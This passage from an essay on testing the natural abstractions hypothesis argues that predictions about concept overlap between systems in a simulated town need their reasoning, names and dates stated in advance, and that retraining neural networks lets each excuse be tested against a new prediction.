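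The same could easily happen with natural abstractions. Suppose Wentworth agreed with Harwood that capable systems in a simulated town should share 80% of their concepts, and the systems turned out to share fewer. Other defenders could then say that the figure was Wentworth's guess and that the hypothesis doesn't imply it. To prevent this, the agreement would have to include the reasoning from the hypothesis to the figure, and other defenders would have to say beforehand whether they accept it. Those who don't could write down their own version and its predictions, with a name and a date, as Harwood's proposal to drop the shared label would require anyway.

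Researchers who work with neural networks have an advantage over those who study brains because they can retrain the same system with a single change. If a defender of the hypothesis blames a failure on the simulated town being too simple, the team can build a richer one, and the defender can predict beforehand what should happen there. A sceptic who attributes a success to shared goals can choose new goals for the next run. Each new excuse then has to come with a prediction, and everyone can see how often those predictions come true.
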